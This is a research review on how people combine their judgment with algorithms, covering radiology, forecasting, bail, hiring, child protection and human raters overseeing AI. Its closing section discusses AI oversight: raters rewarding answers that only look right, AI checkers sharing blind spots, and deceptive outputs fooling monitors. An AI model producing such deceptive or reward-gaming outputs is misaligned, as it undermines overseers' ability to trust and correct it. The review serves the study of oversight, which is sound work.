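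To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of someone who used both sources correctly, giving a weight of 1 to the evidence in their own reading and 1 to whatever the AI's probability added to it. The radiologists behaved as if they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. They also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

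An example shows how this leads to mistakes. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers it harmless and puts the probability at 10%. The AI's estimate is 40%, twice the usual rate, so it looks like evidence for the finding. If the AI's estimate were independent of the radiologist's reading, the right probability would be 23%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would say 16%.

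But the AI's 40% may be based on the same shadow, which the radiologist has already considered. If the AI usually gives 50% for a shadow like this, 40% is mild evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should go below 10%. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although using the AI correctly would have lowered them on average.

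Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight never does worse than without it, because they still move in the right direction, though not far enough. This kind of harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore have improved their judgments when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was not.

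Distrust does not seem to explain the low weight, since only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Lack of effort does not seem to explain it either, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research which found that those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

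The researchers used expert opinions as the right answers, and those opinions can be wrong. The conclusions held when they defined the right answer in other ways and when they used only the clearest cases. The AI dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray, so radiologists would have less to add to a newer system that also uses the clinical history.

People gave AI too little weight in other experiments too. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants held on to their initial assessments even though the AI was often more accurate, but those who believed it was accurate seemed to give it more weight. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people made too little use of AI predictions mainly because they overestimated their own judgment, and less because they underestimated the AI. If this is true more widely, showing reviewers their own error rate may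 help more than showing them the model's.

### Using the same weight every time

The best weight to give a reviewer's judgment varies from case to case. But according to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a planner always goes halfway between the algorithm's prediction and their own. The planner has only a hunch that the first product will sell 140, so they enter 120, moving the forecast by 20 units for no good reason. For the second product, the planner knows that a promotion the algorithm hasn't taken into account will add 60 units. Their own prediction is therefore 160, but they enter 130, which is 30 units too low.

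In an online experiment with predictions for 20 products, this habit raised participants' errors by 20% to 61%. It would be easy to misdiagnose, because the planner would seem to trust the algorithm too much to anyone who looked only at the product with the promotion, and too little to anyone who looked only at the other product. Changing the weight would help with one product and hurt with the other.

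In a further experiment, the researchers told participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it. Participants' errors fell by 25%. The model was still opaque, but people could now work out whether it already took account of what they knew, such as the promotion. In another experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to change the prediction only by the effect of their extra information. This reduced errors by 34%. In the example, people following this advice would leave one prediction at 100 and raise the other to 160.

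These results are some of the most useful for an institution that cannot inspect its model, because a vendor can usually list the model's inputs without revealing the formula. However, the task was unusually clear-cut, because participants knew what their private information was and could convert it into a number of units. An analyst who hears that a commander has been replaced has to guess how much that matters.

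### Does it help to see more of the model?

If people misuse a model because they cannot follow its reasoning, a transparent model or an explanation should help. To test this, researchers have to measure more than accuracy. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and reviewers accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The final answers are right in 720 cases. If an explanation persuades the reviewers to accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, that number rises to 760. Accuracy improves only because the reviewers have become more willing to accept the model's answers. They now catch 40 of its 200 mistakes, down from 80, and accepting every answer would get 800 right.

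In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a large set of experiments comparing transparent and opaque models. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Only some participants could see how much weight the model gave each fact. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions, but they were no more likely to follow them when doing so would have helped. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them.

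In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations of the AI's individual answers did not add to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

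The meta-analyses are consistent with this. In the 2024 one, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but they report no such link for gains over the better of person and AI. One would expect this pattern if explanations mainly increase acceptance and the AI usually performs better than the person. Language models' explanations may be more useful than older ones, which often just highlighted words or parts of an image, but this can't be determined from the update because the experiments differed in other ways too.

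Showing people how confident the model is has had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked participants to predict, with an AI's help, whether people earned more than a certain amount. Showing the AI's confidence led participants to follow it more when it was confident and less when it was not. This is better than accepting more of its answers overall, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate, because participants had little knowledge of their own to contribute when the AI was unsure.

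The radiologists were shown the AI's confidence too, as probabilities, and they did worse when those were intermediate. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average. A reviewer can use a low-confidence warning to see where the model is likely to fail, but someone still has to know the right answer to correct the error.

### How a language model's wording affects trust

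A language model's answer usually conveys confidence through words, and a fluent, detailed answer can sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong. The tests from 2024 showed that asking for a percentage may not help.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers of forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were similarly impressed by length.

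The researchers then changed the wording to match the probability that the model internally gave to its answer, so that low-probability answers were worded as uncertain. Without any training for the readers, this change brought their estimates closer to the models' real accuracy and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

There are two reasons for caution. Participants only had to judge the answers, not replace the wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that replacing them is harder. The change in wording also works only if the model's internal probabilities are informative. A company that made its model sound modest about everything would lower people's trust without helping them tell which answers to trust.

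### Doctors with a language model

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to Margondai and colleagues, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians therefore got almost none of the benefit that was available to them. But they asked GPT-4 their own questions rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis, while the researchers had carefully written the instructions for the test of GPT-4 alone. Some physicians may have asked narrow questions and never seen the answer that scored so well. Showing doctors the model's full diagnosis might improve their results, or it might lead to the automation bias seen in the mammography experiment.

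Goh and colleagues published a second trial in 2025, on decisions about tests and treatment. This time physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The second comparison was imprecise, so physicians with GPT-4 could have been several points better or worse than GPT-4 alone. At most, the trial shows that doctors can use a language model without losing its advantage, not that they improve on it. Both trials used written cases, so the doctors could not learn anything from examining a patient, and both used a model that is now well behind the best.

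### Do professionals lose the gains from stronger models?

If people can match a model but not improve on it, their results should at least improve as models do. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, from small early ones to some of the strongest then available. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Merali also had models do some tasks alone, all of them analysis or writing tasks that needed no outside tools.

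| Who did the work | Average grade |
| --- | --- |
| Professionals without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Professionals with a model | 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |

The models' own grades rose by about 0.5 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The grades of professionals who used the models averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. Professionals using a weak model did better than either they or the model did alone, but those using a strong model produced worse work than the model could have produced by itself.

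The data support this contrast reasonably well. The grades for assisted work come from 167 submissions, and their margin of error allows a rise of up to about 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, roughly half the rise for the models alone. The strongest models' averages are less certain, since Merali graded only 109 answers from 11 models, or about ten each. (Another of Merali's analyses shows grades rising with the model's release date. But it treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the rise comes from having a model at all.)

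Merali concludes that people "actively degrade" the strongest models' work. They may, but the experiment does not establish that their editing lowered the quality. Participants used the model through a chat window and did not start with a finished draft to correct. Some may have asked for help with only part of the task, or described it badly, and so never received an answer that would have scored a 6. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare the best draft each person received from the model with the version they handed in.

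The pay may also have mattered. Participants got $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had no financial reason to aim higher than 5. But that does not explain why the average grade stayed below 5 when submitting a strong model's answer unchanged would often have earned the bonus. Perhaps participants could not tell how good the answer was. They may also have thought they were not supposed to copy it, since Merali lists "evidence of bot usage" among the typical reasons for a grade too low to be paid.

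Professionals do not always lose the benefit of a stronger model. In an earlier trial, also published as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators' grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations and they worked about 12% faster. They may have kept the stronger models' quality because a translator can compare a complete draft with the original sentence by sentence, which is harder to do with a consulting report. The less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, which would make sense if they mostly kept the model's wording. However, the rising grades do not show whether anyone's corrections improved on the model's own translations.

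## Overrides in courts, child protection and hiring

Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot count how many overrides were right, because the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. This can happen in courts, child-protection offices and companies.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. The court can learn whether a defendant would appear for their hearings only if the judge releases them. Similarly, employers don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

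Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and a model would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Seven of those 70 miss court. The judge also releases ten defendants whom the model would have detained, and three of them miss court, so the judge's decisions lead to ten missed appearances. The model would instead have released ten defendants whom the judge detained. Its decisions would have led to seven missed appearances, plus however many of those ten would have missed court.

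| Detained defendants who would have missed court | Missed appearances under the judge | Missed appearances under the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 of 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 of 10 | 10 | 13 |

The court's records are the same in all three rows. A researcher might assume that the ten, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. If two in ten of those defendants miss court, the judge looks slightly worse than the model. This method underrates a judge who detained the ten because they had talked about leaving the country, and who prevented three missed appearances overall. It overrates a judge who detained them because they looked sullen, if all ten would have come to court.

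The gap also affects what judges can learn from experience. If a judge overrides the model to release someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but no one can tell when a judge has overridden it to detain someone who would have caused no trouble.

### Bail judges against a risk model

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) is the most detailed study of overrides in the field. It examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A risk model there adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and current charges. The judge sees a recommendation, scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and the facts behind them, but may not know how the model weighs those facts.

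The model recommended detention in about 16% of cases, but 54% of those defendants were released anyway. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, sometimes because they had not paid bail. Overall, the outcome differed from the recommendation in 18% of cases.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to fill in the missing outcomes. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. If one of them released everyone, that judge's cases would show how often defendants in general commit misconduct, which means missing a hearing or getting arrested again before the case ends. No judge released everyone, but some released over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to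 a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

They then repeated the exercise for defendants with risk scores below a series of cut-offs. Among the roughly 80% whom the model recommended releasing, for example, the estimate was 13.8%. This gave the researchers a model-alone baseline at every release rate. They could compare a judge who released 90% of defendants with the model releasing the 90% it scored as safest, so being more lenient than the model did not in itself count for or against a judge. Without the rota, they could only have used best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the model anywhere from 0% to 98%.

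By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the model and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among the people released. This is a poor result because the model was not hard to beat. Following its recommendations would have lowered the misconduct rate by only about one point compared with releasing everyone, and a more sophisticated model using the same facts would have done about 0.4 points better.

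Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, which would mean that they tended to detain the safer ones. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or 13.2 per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would raise that number only to 14.7, so the 17 detained defendants would have added 1.5, a rate of about 9%. But if the estimate of 14.7 were one point higher, which is well within the margin of error, the rate among detained defendants would be about 15%, almost the same as among those released.

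The share of judges who did worse than chance also varied with the researchers' methods, from 8% to 92%, while the share who did worse than the model was always at least 85%. The 8% figure came from counting only defendants released without money bail, so the judges may have done badly partly because they misjudged who could afford to pay.

### What the better judges did differently

A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. To explain these differences, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the model from the rest. The better group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the model, and the worse group had 3.5 points more. These averages imply that the better group heard about a fifth of the cases.

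The two groups overrode the model about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded facts. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict who did better, although a sample of only 62 judges could be too small to show moderate differences. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, and this was the only clear difference in background.

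The researchers then trained a program to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The two imitations would have produced almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the model's. The better judges' real decisions led to less misconduct than their imitation would have, and the worse judges' decisions led to more. The groups therefore seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning anything the judges knew that was not in the model's data, such as a defence lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the city.

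This argument by elimination does not identify the information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, describes a later version of the study that added details from case reports. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

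The worse judges also reacted more to dramatic events. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions did not reduce the misconduct rate among the people released, and release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

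Given the published margins of error, the difference between the two groups' reactions falls just short of statistical significance. But it fits the finding from forecasting tournaments that about half of superforecasters' advantage came from less noise in their judgments.

### Risk models in other courts

Bail judges elsewhere also make errors that a consistent formula would avoid. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges often released high-risk people charged with minor offences and treated low-risk people charged with serious offences as dangerous. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

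Real courts have not achieved gains close to this size. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk models have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The first randomised trial in a court covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. Decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time, but showing the recommendation made no significant difference to error rates.

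Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that this trial evaluated only one judge. The judges in the bail study differed so much that a result for one of them is weak evidence about the rest. In the one-judge trial, the recommendations would have produced more errors than the unaided decisions did, because too many of them were for cash bail. An institution therefore can't assume that its model is more accurate than the people who use it.

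Recommendations can strongly affect decisions in marginal cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it will be blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. The overall release rate may still change little if few cases are marginal.

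### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compared managers who often overrode a hiring test with managers who seldom did, because employers have no equivalent of the court's rota to fill in the missing outcomes. The study covered 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and a secret formula rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour and could hire whomever they liked.

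The companies paid for weeks of training, but people in these jobs typically left after about three months, so the researchers measured success mainly by how long each person stayed. The test helped predict this. Green hires stayed 12 days longer on average than yellow ones, who stayed 18 days longer than red ones. After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, even though managers could ignore it. But this result compares managers who had the test with managers who did not, so it doesn't show whether the overrides helped.

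To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. A manager who hired one yellow applicant and left three green ones unhired made three exceptions. They divided the total by the largest number possible with the same applicants and openings, because a manager with only green applicants cannot make any. The resulting rate averaged 22%.

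Managers who overrode the test more often made hires who left sooner, even when compared with managers at the same location who had similarly rated applicants. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something useful, those who did it most should have made the best hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistakes.

The companies' data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would wrongly seem to have overridden the test. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing managers who faced similar conditions, but they could not see who had declined an offer. The result also describes managers' averages, so some exceptions may have been excellent, and banning them all could have lost good hires.

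A high override rate was therefore a warning sign among these managers but not among the bail judges, whose better and worse groups overrode about equally often. To identify its weaker reviewers, an institution has to look at how their overrides turned out.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

The strongest field evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. A model scored each family from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier reports, public benefits, criminal cases and mental health care. Staff saw the score without an explanation. The riskiest calls also carried the label "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

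The county later discovered that the software had been feeding zeros into the model in place of some facts. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

| Calls | Share investigated |
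| --- | --- |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

In the first two rows, staff investigated about twice the share of calls when the model had underestimated the risk. If they had followed the score blindly, the two shares would have been the same. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families they visited with the same range of scores. The visits therefore seem to have been worthwhile, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes that staff decided not to visit.

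Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated most of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, a rate only nine percentage points lower than for all calls with that label. What the callers said may still have justified some of those investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they had information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's database, which still contained the correct records. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed. The researchers wonder whether new staff trained with the score from the start would do as well.

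This study is weaker evidence for human review than it may seem, because it treats the recalculated score as the right answer. It shows that staff could often tell when the model had malfunctioned, but not that they could improve on it when it worked. Someone who ignored the score and read the records would have produced much the same pattern. The staff did not ignore it, though, since they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory before the county introduced the model and 71% afterwards.

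### What the reviewers could see

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar model in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report of possible abuse and decided whether to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score that estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The model based the score mainly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation.

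The researchers measured harm with state hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. When teams could see the score, an index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, although that result was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Repeat reports and foster care placements showed no clear change.

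When the teams had the score, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, but they seem to have become better at choosing between children with similar scores. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams did not have the score and 0.1 above when they did. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted teams to discuss how a family's situation had changed.

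These results show that the score helped the teams, but the trial had no group in which the model decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the model. The teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and model together outperformed either alone, but on child harm, their evidence that the combination outperformed the model alone is suggestive at best.

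Still, reviewers appear to have done much better in child protection than in bail courts, most likely because of the information they could see. Social workers had the allegation itself, which was new, directly relevant and missing from the model in every case. Bail judges also saw things that the model did not, but the score already included the charges and criminal record. The remaining information was a mixture of useful facts and distractions, and only a minority of judges could tell them apart.

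*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as two reasons for allowing overrides. The fault in Allegheny County is an example of a data error, and Meehl's broken leg is an example of an unusual fact. The bail judges went against the model in 18% of all cases and in more than half of those where it recommended detention, which is probably far more often than either reason applied.

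The studies also tested different abilities. Reviewers who are good at noticing a broken model could still be bad at improving on a working one. Suppose that overrides lose two right decisions per 100 cases when the model's data are correct, but gain 30 per 100 when the data are faulty. Review then improves accuracy only if more than one case in 16 has faulty data. If faults are rarer, it would be better to have software check the model's inputs against the original records.

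### When reviewers have other aims

A judge might release a defendant who has young children, even if the judge expects the defendant to miss court. The decision looks like a bad prediction when scored on missed appearances, but the judge made a trade-off that was not part of the model. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is the most obvious defence of reviewers who seem to do worse than a model.

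The defence is weaker in the bail study because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the worse judges were pursuing some other goal. Judges who sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness should have had smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, but the worse judges tended to have larger gaps. They also tended to do worse when the researchers counted only missed hearings or only new arrests, though the relationship was weaker for violent arrests, which were rare. These checks do not cover every possible aim, such as sparing a defendant's children.

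Hoffman and colleagues considered a similar defence of the hiring managers, who might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

In sentencing, judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk model that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in this study, judges departed from the model's advice partly because of age, employment and marriage, usually to be more lenient, and also tended to give black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied. Leniency towards a young offender may reflect a legitimate view about punishment, but a harsher sentence because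 of race does not, and a score based only on reoffending cannot separate the two.

In child protection, the child at greatest risk is not always the one a visit would help most. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated by the county in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little for them. A social worker can therefore agree with the model's prediction and still be right not to investigate.

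Some decisions have no agreed outcome to judge them against. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions, where nobody can say for certain which applicants should have been admitted. The researchers varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for an application. This kind of experiment can measure how much a score influences reviewers, but not whether they are right to override it.

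## People judging AI outputs in tests of AI oversight

Companies that build language models depend on people to judge what the models produce. During training, raters score or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like those the raters preferred. People also check samples of the model's output before release and investigate suspicious behaviour afterwards. A loan officer's mistake affects one applicant, but if raters repeatedly reward answers that only look right, the model learns to produce more of them.

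Judging AI outputs gets harder as models improve. A rater can check a one-line answer in a minute or two, but not a long report or a record of hundreds of actions by an AI agent. Stronger models also make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are harder to find.

Developers could use AI models as raters instead, and many already do for some tasks. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) warns that an AI rater may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, and that deceptive outputs may fool it. Someone also has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to combine human and AI raters, often called amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. Early results were mixed. People did better with the help of CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' work, but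 person and model together did no better than the model alone.

Three studies have since tested people, AI and combinations of the two on the same questions. Rishub Jain led or supervised all three, so they are not independent of each other.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users. High-quality raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated these labels as correct.

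The study's AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its final answer was the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict, so 45 out of 50 would count as 90%.

The researchers also paid 475 people from the recruitment website Prolific to check the sentences without AI help. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, below the AI's 87.7%.

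Jain and colleagues then tried routing, in which a rule decides which cases go to people. They used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the people's majority verdict otherwise. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | People right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
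| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Routing raised accuracy to 89.3%, getting about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone. It worked because the sentences that were difficult for the AI were only somewhat harder for people. On those sentences, the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points, while people's fell by about 11.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing that it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing 62%.

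They next tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. It could easily have made them less accurate, because the AI was less accurate than people on these sentences. The researchers tried ten kinds of help, which showed people different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations worked better. These helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a relevant quotation is useful even to someone who draws a different conclusion from it. With this kind of help, routing reached 91.3% accuracy. If the same 280 sentences went to people, they must have got about 85% right, up from 71%.

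This is one of the clearest cases in which people and a stronger AI together beat the AI alone. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that revealed the AI's opinion made them less accurate. A company that tested the tool on new raters and then kept using it for a year could therefore end up worse off without noticing.

### A wider range of questions

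Xu and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, including questions on long reading passages, graduate-level science, general facts and deception detection. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people from Prolific answered it without help.

The researchers left out one test on which the AI scored 98.3%, because people would have had almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and scored the results on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. Routing was right on 69.3%, only about four more questions than the AI alone.

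One reason for the tiny gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The figures also imply that people were wrong and the AI right on about 28% of the questions. To match the AI alone, a routing rule would have to be about three times as likely to choose the human answer when only the human was right as when only the AI was right.

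People came closest to the AI's accuracy in detecting deception. In Hidden Agenda, one of the three deception tests, they were essentially tied, with people answering 50 of 60 questions correctly and the AI 49. On the science questions, the AI led by 24 points. This suggests that the value of human raters depends heavily on the task, so a result from fact-checking may not apply to, say, graduate-level chemistry.

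Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone (37.7%). Most of the improvement came from questions the AI answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which could be due to chance.

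In the other method, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and left the rest to the person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the reading passages and 10 points on one set of factual questions, although each figure is based on only about 30 questions. The method had no effect on accuracy in the deception tests. Xu and colleagues think this is because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively, which distracted raters from what they were supposed to judge.

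### The largest test

The 2026 study by Shi and colleagues used tasks closer to those of AI oversight. Its 416 raters, again from Prolific, gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight data sets. They judged, for example, whether a plan for an AI agent was safe, whether a model was lying and which of two replies a user would prefer. Three people judged each item without help, three more with one kind of AI help and another three with a second kind.

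Here people and AI were almost equally accurate. The unaided majority was right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have reached 78.0%.

Conditions for routing were much better in the study by Shi and colleagues than in the one by Xu and colleagues. A rule needed to be only about 1.2 times as likely to choose the human answer when only the person was right as when only Sonnet was right. Yet across the 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and confidence measure that Shi and colleagues tested, the routed answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better of person and AI.

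That comparison puts routing at a disadvantage, because the better of the two could be people on one task and the AI on the next, and an institution would not know beforehand which to choose. But it also gives routing an advantage, because the researchers reported the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, which an institution could not do either. Given that advantage, the rules should have done better if confidence were a good guide.

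### Why confidence did not identify the right cases

A routing rule must select the questions that a person is more likely than the AI to answer correctly. The AI's low confidence is a poor guide to these, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The table compares accuracy on the questions where the AI was least confident.

| Study | AI on its least confident questions | Unaided people on the same questions |
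| --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 37.7% | 28.4% |

Sending people the questions the AI was unsure about improved the fact-checking results. In the broader test, sending all such questions to unaided people would have lowered accuracy, even though the AI was right to be unsure. An institution therefore needs to know how well its reviewers do on these cases before it uses low confidence to trigger human review.

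The confidence scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed in much the same way for both. In the larger study, if one right answer were paired with one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Many wrong answers therefore have high confidence, and a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to people will miss them, however skilled those people are.

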